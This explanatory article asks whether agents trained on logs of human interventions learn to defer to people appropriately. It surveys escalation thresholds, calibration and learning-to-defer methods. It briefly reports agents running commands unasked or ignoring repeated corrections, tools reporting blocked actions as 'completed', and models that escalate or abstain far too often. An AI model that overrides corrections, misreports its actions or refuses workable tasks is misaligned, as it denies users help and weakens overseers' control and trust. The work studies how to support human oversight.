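# Do Models Trained on Records of Human Intervention Learn Appropriate Deference?

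## What a record of human interventions contains

AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer, or clicking and typing on a website. People watch many of these agents work, and sometimes refuse an action, halt a run or take over. The software usually logs these interventions, and developers can train a model on the log to judge for itself when to defer to a person. It is not yet known whether such a model defers in the right cases or merely picks up the habits of whoever was watching.

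The following entry from a coding agent's log is fictional, but the case is based on an example in Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for programmers who build agents on the company's Claude models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | The user has asked the agent to tidy a project folder before a release |
| Proposed command | `rm -r old_reports/` (delete the folder of old reports) |
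| Decision | Reject |
| Source of the decision | The user, who answered "No" at the prompt |
| Message to the agent | Compress the files into an archive instead |
| Command run instead | `tar -czf old_reports.tar.gz old_reports/` |

The *reviewer* is the person who watches the system and may step in, here the user. An *intervention* is any act by which a person stops, changes or takes over what the system is doing or is about to do. A *pause* stops the run before anyone has decided what to do next, as would have happened if the user in the table had only halted the agent to look through the folder first. Instead, the user replaced the agent's decision with their own, which is an *override*. In an *escalation*, the system itself hands a decision to a person. An *intervention record* is logged data on the situation, the system's proposed action, whether a person intervened, and what happened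 instead.

The software shows the prompt in the table because no rule approves the command in advance, whether or not the model is uncertain about it, so the prompt is not quite an escalation. The model escalates when it calls a separate tool that puts a question to the user, such as which database a new project should use. Both requests reach the user through the same channel, so a careless reader of the log would treat them as the same thing.

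Real logs contain less information than the table. *Monitoring*, Anthropic's manual for the logging functions of its coding agent Claude Code, describes an event that stores the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. The source can be the user's answer, a prompt that the user dismissed without answering, a standing rule, or a script. The text of the command appears only if someone has switched on detailed logging. A refused call produces no result, so the archive command appears later as a separate event. To get a full intervention record, one has to combine these events with the session transcript.

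Some entries are also wrong or misleading. An application can let the user edit a command before it runs, but the log shows this override as "accept", and the agent isn't told about the change. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged permission prompts that had failed for technical reasons as refusals by the user. *ACP*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes the opposite error, in which the tool blocked a refused action but reported it as "completed".

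Researchers define "intervention" differently, which makes rates hard to compare across datasets. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The share rises to 50.2% when corrections, rejections and failure reports are also counted. (Language models did most of that labelling, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.) *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts even a question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices as a correction. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts the comments that developers address to the agent during a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. In *Modeling Distinct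 Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) mark the steps at which a person pauses a web agent or takes over from it.

Similar records exist outside software. Safety drivers take the wheel of self-driving cars, factory workers stop robot arms, physicians dismiss alerts from prescribing systems, judges depart from what a risk score recommends, and content moderators restore posts that a filter removed. Judges have to decide every case, so the record also includes the cases where they agreed with the system. A car or a coding agent may carry on unless someone acts, so the absence of an intervention in its log can mean either that the reviewer approved or that the reviewer was not looking.

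### Asking, stopping and adopting a correction

*Deference* is giving way to a person. It covers asking before acting, stopping when told to, and adopting a correction, and a system can do any one of these without the other two. An industrial robot with an emergency button stops whenever someone presses it, but it never asks before acting, and after a restart it repeats the movement that alarmed the worker. An agent that works on a pull request unattended may adopt every comment in its next revision without ever having asked a question or obeyed an instruction to stop. Another agent might ask which of two databases to use, set up the one the user did not choose, and carry on when the user tells it to stop.

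Two sessions from Baumann and colleagues are milder cases of the same thing. In one, the user wanted an edit to a README file, the text that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The agent stopped when told to, but it had not asked before running the commands. In the other session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's repeated corrections.

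A log can contain plenty of evidence about one of these behaviours and little about another. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, somewhat less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on 500,000 sessions with the same product, reports that the agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters of one logging tool, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a model trained only on refusals sees no examples of good questions, nor does training only on questions show it how to behave after a refusal.

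### What a model can learn from the record

Developers can train a model to predict the reviewer's intervention, to imitate the corrected action, or to treat the intervention as a penalty. An early experiment with human oversight produced the data needed for all three. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn Atari video games by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward). At each step the person saw the game state *s* and the program's proposed action *a*. If the action was catastrophic, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the person sent a safe action *a\** to the game instead, and the program received a penalty *r\** in place of its normal reward. The log stored every pair (*s*, *a*) with a label for whether the person had blocked the action. After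 four and a half hours, a classifier trained on those labels took over the blocking from the person.

The classifier is an early *intervention predictor*, a model that estimates the probability that a reviewer will intervene at a given step. Guo and colleagues write the quantity for their web agent as

p(*y*ₜ = 1 | *o*ₜ, *â*ₜ, *τ*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is 1 if the person intervenes at step *t*, *o*ₜ is the page as it stands, *â*ₜ is the action that the agent proposes, and *τ*ₜ₋₁ is everything that has happened so far. Their model then outputs one of two instructions, to ask the user or to continue. There is a quiet step in this. The label records that a person stepped in, often unasked, and the output is a question put to the person. The step is sound only if the moments at which people step in are also the moments at which they would want a question.

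The training uses differ in what the model takes from the record:

- A predictor learns when a reviewer is likely to act, and leaves the agent's own choice of actions as it was.
- Imitation teaches the agent what to do in that situation, so it needs the replacement action as well as the refusal.
- A penalty makes the agent less likely to propose the refused action again, but carries no information about what to do instead.

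From the entry in the table, a predictor would learn to expect a problem at the `rm` command, and an imitator would learn to write the `tar` command. An agent that received only a penalty would delete less. It might start making archives or leave the folder untouched, and the penalty alone does not favour archiving over leaving the folder alone.

Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties alone. They gave one agent large penalties for catastrophes without blocking it, and its catastrophe rate fell but never seemed to approach zero. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad the forbidden zone was unless it occasionally went back there. The classifier did better in Pong because it was separate from the agent and kept checking its actions. It held back even an agent that had earlier been trained with rewards for entering the zone. That agent was under control but had not learned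 to defer to anyone, and whether a system accepts correction of its own accord (its *corrigibility*) is a separate matter.

### Calibration and rare events

A predictor is well *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance of intervention to each of 100 steps. If the reviewer intervenes at about 80 of them, the predictor is calibrated for such steps. If the reviewer intervenes at only 50, its probabilities are too high.

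Developers measure this on a *test set*, a group of cases they leave out of *training*, the stage when the model learns from examples. Guo and colleagues split their data by whole sessions, so no step in the test set came from a session the model had trained on.

Interventions are usually the rarer outcome, which is called *class imbalance*. The data of Guo and colleagues has about one step with an intervention for every seven without. A model that always answers "continue" would be right 87.5% of the time but would never ask for human input. A model that gave every step a 12.5% probability of intervention would be calibrated on average but equally useless, because it could not tell which steps were more likely to prompt an intervention. A developer also has to choose the probability of intervention at which the system acts. Saunders and colleagues set theirs low because they preferred many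 needless blocks to a single missed catastrophe.

### The need for a person and the habits of a reviewer

An intervention record shows when a reviewer stepped in, but not whether the person's decision was worth the interruption. *Appropriate deference* means deferring when, and only when, it is. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 steps a 20% chance of intervention, and the reviewer intervenes at 20 of them. If a careful examination later finds that a person's decision was worth the interruption at only 5 of the 100 steps, the predictor is perfectly calibrated to the reviewer but four times too high as an estimate of need. A model trained on the record may therefore learn when this reviewer tends to step in rather than when a person is needed.

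People may interrupt an agent even when it has done nothing wrong. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 19%, the agent was not necessarily at fault, because the user had received enough help to go on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their mind about the requirements (5%). Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often than new users, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, partly because they more often let it run without approving each action. Guo and colleagues sorted their 20 participants into four groups by how often they intervened and whether they handed control back, and excluded the group that rarely intervened from both training and test data.

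Reviewers may disagree even when they look at the same thing. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators independently marked the same 56 actions of one coding agent, with identical instructions about when it should pause, reflect or clarify. The study uses only labels from a second round, which it cites as a sign of how hard the task is to specify.

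A log with no interventions is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated permission prompts without looking at them closely. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe agent failures as the hardest to notice. Newer logs may also contain fewer human decisions, because a classifier now does much of the reviewing by default on several Claude Code plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

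*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses need more directly by labelling an agent's proposed actions according to whether an intervention would help the agent finish its task. "Redirect" marks a mistake the agent can fix itself after a hint, and "hard-pause" marks a point where progress depends on information, permission or access that only a person can give. Many errors therefore call for an intervention but not a human, a distinction most logs do not record. A language model wrote the labels using evidence of what happened next, and human auditors rejected 25.3% of the interventions it suggested. Some hard-pause examples come from moments when an agent asked its user a question, which does not establish that it needed to ask. Each session took only one course, so the labels are hindsight judgements about how another course would have gone.

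## When deferring to a person is the right choice

Whether a system should interrupt a person for a decision depends on how likely the system is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be and how burdensome it is to ask. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analyzes this trade-off for pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs into classes. Chow's machine has a *reject option*, meaning that it may decline to classify an input and leave it to someone else. A machine that rejects more inputs makes fewer errors but saves less work. Chow's rule is to classify an input when its most likely class is probable enough, and to reject it otherwise. How probable is enough depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

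*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes using a single number *c*, the cost of a rejection when an error costs 1. If *c* is 0.2, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. The answer is "yes" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimate has to be accurate mainly around the two cut-offs.

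An input can also be hard because it is unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate reason to reject. Chow's rule helps less in this case, because the model's probabilities may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. The agent makes a prediction that has probability *p* of being right. If it escalates, the person pays a labour cost *c_l*, the time and effort of deciding. If it acts and turns out to be wrong, the person pays a larger error cost *c_w*. Acting correctly costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − *p*) *c_w*, and asking is cheaper when

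*c_l* < (1 − *p*) *c_w*,

which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. It is Chow's cut-off with *c* equal to *c_l* / *c_w*.

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Counting the harm of one question as 1, an agent with a 90% chance of being right has an expected harm from acting of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it should act. At 60%, the expected harm is 1.6, so it should ask. The threshold falls to 50% if mistakes are only twice as bad as questions, and rises to 95% if they are twenty times as bad. An agent that asks whenever it has any doubt acts as if questions had no downside.

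The agent can only compare the threshold with its own estimate of *p*. Suppose that estimate is always 10 points too high. At a cost ratio of 4, the agent asks whenever its estimate is below 75%, which means whenever the true probability is below 65%. Its effective threshold is therefore 65%, and between 65% and 75% it acts when it should ask. At a true probability of 70%, for example, the expected loss is 1.2 from acting and 1 from asking. An agent that is 10 points underconfident has an effective threshold of 85%, so it asks unnecessarily when the true probability is between 75% and 85%.

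The same 10-point error does more damage when mistakes are more serious. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as deferring, an agent should act only when its probability of being right is above 95%. The overconfident agent acts at a true probability of 85%, where its expected loss is 3, compared with 1 for deferring. The underconfident agent never acts, because its estimate cannot rise above 90%.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves a more general limit for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through. If the small model uses the right threshold, its average loss from miscalibration is at most the penalty for an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. Shaikh also simulated failures that gave the same signals as successes. When these made up 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model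 asked for help 37% of the time instead of 47%.

### Wrong confidence or wrong threshold

When an agent acts at a true probability of 65% but should have asked a person, an observer can't tell from the action alone what went wrong. The agent may have estimated 75% and applied the right threshold, or it may have estimated 65% correctly but treated mistakes as less serious than they are. A developer would fix the first fault by recalibrating the agent's estimates, and the second by giving it better information about how serious mistakes are. The two faults can also cancel out. An agent that is 10 points overconfident and has a threshold 10 points too high asks in exactly the right cases, so correcting only its confidence would make it ask too often.

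In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and recorded how confident each model was in its choices. They then offered the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its implicit confidence threshold, the point where it was as likely to abstain as to answer, was about 77% under a prompt that urged caution.

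Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence and the abstention threshold separately. In Gemma 3 27B, they added a pattern to the internal activations that raised or lowered confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. About two thirds of the effect came through the change in confidence, and about a quarter through a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. With GPT-4o, they changed the instruction instead, naming a confidence level below which the model should abstain. GPT-4o abstained more as that level rose, but it was far too cautious. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. Its confidence was well calibrated on average, so the excess caution came mostly from applying too high a threshold.

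Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the opposite error. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which was appropriate because a penalty does not affect the chance of being right. Wang and colleagues then used each model's stated confidence and the correct threshold to decide for it whether to answer. On a very hard exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties.

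They read the result as a failure to act on uncertainty that the models could express. That explains only part of the result, because all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of about 91% on that exam, with an average calibration error of 84 points. Even the right threshold cannot help much when confidence is so poorly calibrated.

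### Irreversible actions, late answers and fallible reviewers

The formula assumes that costs are known and fixed, that the person answers in time, and that the answer is right. Each assumption fails in ordinary use, although some failures can be fixed with a small correction.

An irreversible action can be treated as a case with a large *c_w*, but *c_w* is easy to underestimate. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later in a task, so *c_w* includes all its later consequences. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, the agent should act only when it is at least 99% confident, and small errors in confidence become serious. An agent that is right 97% of the time but estimates 99.5% will act, with an expected loss three times that of asking.

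The formula is a one-shot comparison of expected costs, so it ignores the value of keeping the ability to act differently when new information arrives. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the economists Arrow and Fisher, who demonstrated this value in 1974. One can add it as a cost *v* that the agent incurs by acting now, even if the action looks correct, and that a person could avoid by waiting. The threshold becomes 1 − (*c_l* − *v*) / *c_w*. With a cost ratio of 4 and *v* equal to half the cost of a question, the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. If *v* is greater than the cost of a question, the agent should always ask.

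Some designers don't rely on a probability to decide when an agent should defer. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes of reversibility, and by default its software asks a person about three of them. The classes are needed because some actions can be only partly undone. For example, a public message can be deleted, but its readers may remember it. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) requires more evidence when a robot's mistake would be more serious. The robot may reach for a spare part as long as nothing it knows rules the action out, because finding an empty slot wastes only seconds. Before it removes a module from a unit that may be under power, it must verify every precondition and have permission from the ground. These requirements protect against an overconfident estimate, which could still pass a higher threshold, but they will also delay some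 actions that would have been fine.

A reviewer who answers late adds the cost of the delay, *d*, to the cost of asking. The threshold below which the agent should ask is then 1 − (*c_l* + *d*) / *c_w*. At a cost ratio of 4, a delay that costs as much as asking lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A delay that costs three times as much as asking lowers it to zero, so the agent should never ask. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time, a person cannot approve each action, and the choice is between letting the system act alone and not automating the task. For an action that is both urgent and irreversible, a designer may have to choose a safe fallback in advance.

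An agent can also ask a person to decide and later take the decision back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for users at the University of Southern California. The assistants ran for more than six months and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. They often transferred control several times, for example because a user had not responded. The unanswered questions might look like mistakes in a log, but asking a user and then acting alone if no answer comes can be a sensible plan.

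A reviewer may also know less than the model. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model this cannot happen, because they define the right answer as the one the human prefers. That makes sense when the question is which layout a user likes, but not when it is whether a command will corrupt a database. Shaikh's formula allows for a helper who is right with probability *q*. Asking then costs *c_l* + (1 − *q*) *c_w*, and the threshold becomes

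*q* − *c_l* / *c_w*.

If the reviewer is always right, this is the same as the original rule, which sets the threshold for acting at 75% when the cost ratio is 4. At the same cost ratio, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold to 65%, and one who is right 60% of the time lowers it to 35%. So an agent that acts at 65% may be overconfident by 10 points, or it may have correctly allowed for its reviewer's errors.

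The relevant measure is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the agent passes on, which tend to be the hard ones. Shaikh tested a small and a large coding model on 257 programming tasks. The large model solved 80.9% of them overall, but only 55.7% of those the small model had failed. Many human reviewers are probably also less accurate on the cases an agent passes on, which is one reason to use a rule that compares model and expert case by case. None of these formulas has a term for authority, though a user may be entitled to decide about their own files even when the agent knows more about them.

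### What eight models did

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared the rule with the behaviour of eight language models from four families. They used four large datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, of ethical dilemmas for a self-driving car, served as a check. (The six models that they tested on it escalated 68% to 98% of the dilemmas when given the same kind of hint as in the main test.)

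Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy stated in the hint to see how accurate a prediction had to be before a model would implement it. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

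The last column below follows from the formula. It gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |

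A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even for a prediction that is certain to be right. Model size does not explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model has a much lower threshold than its smaller counterpart. Most of the thresholds are not wrong in themselves, because the prompts in this part of the experiment gave no costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally go from an agent that treats a mistake as eleven times as bad as a question to one that treats it as about twice as bad. The exact values are rough because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

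To estimate confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and measured how often each model escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had with a hint of 90% accuracy, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. The inference assumes that a model's threshold for escalating stays the same without the hint, so it is less direct than the confidence measurements of Kumaran and colleagues.

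A model's confidence did not predict its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B's estimate of its own accuracy was 97%, far too high, yet it still escalated most of the time. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points underconfident on loans and up to 27 points overconfident on toxic comments, and no single threshold can correct both errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* addresses a similar problem in image classification, where Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

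DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to get two of the models to use the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, gave them more room to reason before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the choice the rule prescribes.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
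| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores in the first and third rows depend on costs that the models weren't given, so low scores there are expected. Qwen3.5-9B's results are more informative because giving it the costs barely helped until it could also reason about them. More reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out.

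### Teaching the rule

Finally, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to subtract the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The examples came from the hotel, loan and Wikipedia data, with six cost ratios between 2 and 50. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of test cases on nearly every combination of dataset and wording, with a low of 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

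Without the hint, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

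Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that estimating one's own accuracy is the harder part. They had a related model, Qwen3-14B, answer trivia questions or abstain at a requested confidence threshold, without telling it how accurate it was. Reinforcement learning with a reward that matched the threshold gave no consistent improvement. A separate model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge which ones to release, did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it again beat the filter but scored worse than never answering.

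The perfect score in *Act or Escalate?* therefore shows that a fairly small model can learn to apply a rule for deference, even to a new subject, if someone supplies the accuracy and the costs. The same model had mostly ignored the costs when it was only told about them. But the training target was a calculation. The human decisions in the datasets determined which predictions were right, and no example recorded a person stepping in, so the result doesn't show whether models trained on real interventions learn anything similar.

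An intervention record usually shows neither how likely an error was nor how serious the consequences would have been. A reviewer who often stops an agent may think it is often wrong, or may mind its mistakes more than other people would, but the label is the same in both cases. A model trained on these labels learns the reviewer's confidence in the agent and threshold for stepping in without separating the two. This becomes a problem when the consequences change, for example when an agent moves from a test database to a live one. Shaikh therefore advises against training a model directly on whether to escalate. If the estimate of success is separate from the threshold, a developer can recalculate the threshold for the new consequences, whereas a model that learned the decision as a whole must be retrained.

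## How learning to defer works

People, like models, are more reliable on some cases than on others, and a single threshold for asking does not account for this. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that does, by training a predictor together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) as an extension of Chow's reject option.

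One of their examples is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass a patient on to a doctor who runs further tests. Suppose the model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A reject option would send every patient it is unsure about to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse than the model at recognising this kind of melanoma, these patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should pass patients on more often than it would based on its own uncertainty alone.

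### The joint loss and the optimal rule

The system has a classifier *h*, a deferral rule *r* and an expert. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, the classifier outputs *h*(*x*). The rule outputs 0 if the classifier's answer should stand and 1 if the expert should decide. The expert's answer, *m*, may draw on information that the classifier lacks, such as the doctor's extra tests.

Madras and colleagues add up the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps and the expert's loss on the cases it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a version that simply counts errors:

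*L*(*h*, *r*) = E( 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ).

Here E is the average over all cases, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms can be nonzero in each case, so *L* is the error rate of the classifier and the expert working together. Madras and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to Chow's if the expert's loss is the same on every case.

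The best rule follows from comparing the two options one case at a time. If the classifier decides, its best answer is the most probable one. Call the probability of that answer *b*(*x*). If the expert decides, the answer is right with probability *a*(*x*), the expert's accuracy on cases that look like *x*. The expected loss is 1 − *b*(*x*) in the first case and 1 − *a*(*x*) in the second, so the optimal rule is to defer when

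*a*(*x*) ≥ *b*(*x*).

Mozannar and Sontag note that the rule can also include a penalty *c* for asking, which makes it *a*(*x*) − *c* ≥ *b*(*x*). This is Shaikh's threshold for a fallible helper, except that the helper's accuracy now varies from case to case.

The table applies the rule to 100 patients, using invented accuracies. In the last column, each question counts as a twentieth of an error.

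| Group | Patients | Classifier right | Doctor right | If asking is free | If asking costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented lesions | 50 | 96% | 98% | Defer | Classify |
| Lesions on scarred skin | 30 | 70% | 90% | Defer | Defer |
| Unpigmented lesions | 20 | 60% | 45% | Classify | Classify |

The classifier alone would make 19 errors and the doctor alone 15. If there is no penalty for asking the doctor, the optimal rule sends 80 patients to the doctor and leads to 12 errors. With the penalty, it sends only 30 and leads to 13 errors. If the system assumed that the doctor was infallible, its threshold at this penalty would be 95%, so it would also send the patients with unpigmented lesions to the doctor. It would then make 16 errors, one more than if the doctor had seen everyone.

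Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer to that doctor less often for that group. Madras and colleagues simulated biased and inconsistent decision-makers, and found that models trained to defer could still make the whole system more accurate or fairer. A model trained this way need not copy its reviewer's faults, because it can learn to decide the cases that the reviewer gets wrong instead of deferring. But it can only learn this from data that show when the reviewer was wrong.

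### Training the classifier and the rule together

A simpler method is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and let either the classifier or the expert decide each case, depending on which is more likely to be right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this also leads to the optimal rule. But according to Mozannar and Sontag, the classifier cannot adapt to the expert, so it uses much of its limited capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway.

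They demonstrated this with simulated data from two groups. The expert followed the best possible rule on one group, and the classifier could draw only a straight boundary. Over 200 trials, joint training beat the simpler method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Joint training also helped when data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they simulated an expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method.

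### Why the joint loss needs a substitute

Developers train a neural network by changing its numerical weights in small steps that reduce a loss. They cannot use the joint loss to choose these steps, because it changes only when a decision flips between right and wrong. A small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged.

A cleverer search does not remove the difficulty in general. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, consider a classifier and a deferral rule that each draw one straight boundary through the data. Even if some such pair makes no errors at all, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair that is noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless NP = RP. (That equation would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.)

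The proof uses an expert who answers "no" to everything. The rule and classifier together then answer "yes" only where the rule keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes". Finding a good pair therefore means finding two boundaries at once from examples of where both conditions hold, which earlier work had shown to be hard. With no expert, an efficient algorithm can find a single perfect boundary whenever one exists. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method that works on moderately sized problems.

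The usual solution is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that a computer can minimise in place of the real one. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. If there are *K* classes, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, one for each class and one for deferral, written ⊥. A standard function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If *p_y* is the share of the correct class and *p*⊥ the share of deferral, the loss on one case is

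−log *p_y* − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*⊥.

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the correct class has a large share. The second applies only if the expert was right, and it is small when deferral has a large share. If the expert was wrong, training therefore raises the correct class's share and lowers deferral's. If the expert was right, the first term favours the correct class and the second favours deferral, and the balance depends on how often the expert is right on similar cases.

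At the minimum, each class has the share P(*y* | *x*) / (1 + *a*(*x*)), and deferral has *a*(*x*) / (1 + *a*(*x*)). Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish between patients with lesions on scarred skin, and 70% of these lesions are benign. The doctor is right 90% of the time, so *a*(*x*) is 0.9 and the shares are 0.37 for benign, 0.16 for malignant and 0.47 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the system asks the doctor. Dividing all the probabilities by 1 + *a*(*x*) does not change their order, so picking the largest share always gives the same decision as the optimal rule.

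This property is called *consistency*. If a surrogate is consistent, a developer who minimises it perfectly also minimises the loss that matters. A real network, with limited data and a limited number of weights, may not get close to the minimum.

Consistency can still matter in practice. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to several classes and proved that the extended loss is not consistent. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with it never deferred. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring never appeared to help. Mozannar and Sontag also describe a variant of their own loss that gives less weight to cases the expert gets right, which leaves the classifier freer to specialise. This variant can work better with a limited model, but it is not guaranteed to be consistent.

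### Estimating how often the expert is right

A consistent loss leads to the right decision but not necessarily to reliable probabilities. Developers also need reliable probabilities, for example to recalculate when the model should defer if mistakes become more serious. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines the estimates of expert accuracy recovered from Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

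At the minimum of the loss, *p*⊥ equals *a*(*x*) / (1 + *a*(*x*)), so the estimate of the expert's accuracy is *p*⊥ / (1 − *p*⊥). If the network gives deferral a share of 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%. Any share above one half gives an impossible accuracy, and softmax allows such shares. With a perfect expert and a classifier that can only guess between two classes, the shares should be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A network that gave deferral 0.9 would also defer, but the estimated accuracy would be 900%.

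Their experiment on CIFAR-10 used a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The model's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of test images. Capping these estimates at 100% still left the model overconfident in the expert. The average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, known as the *expected calibration error*, was 7.6%.

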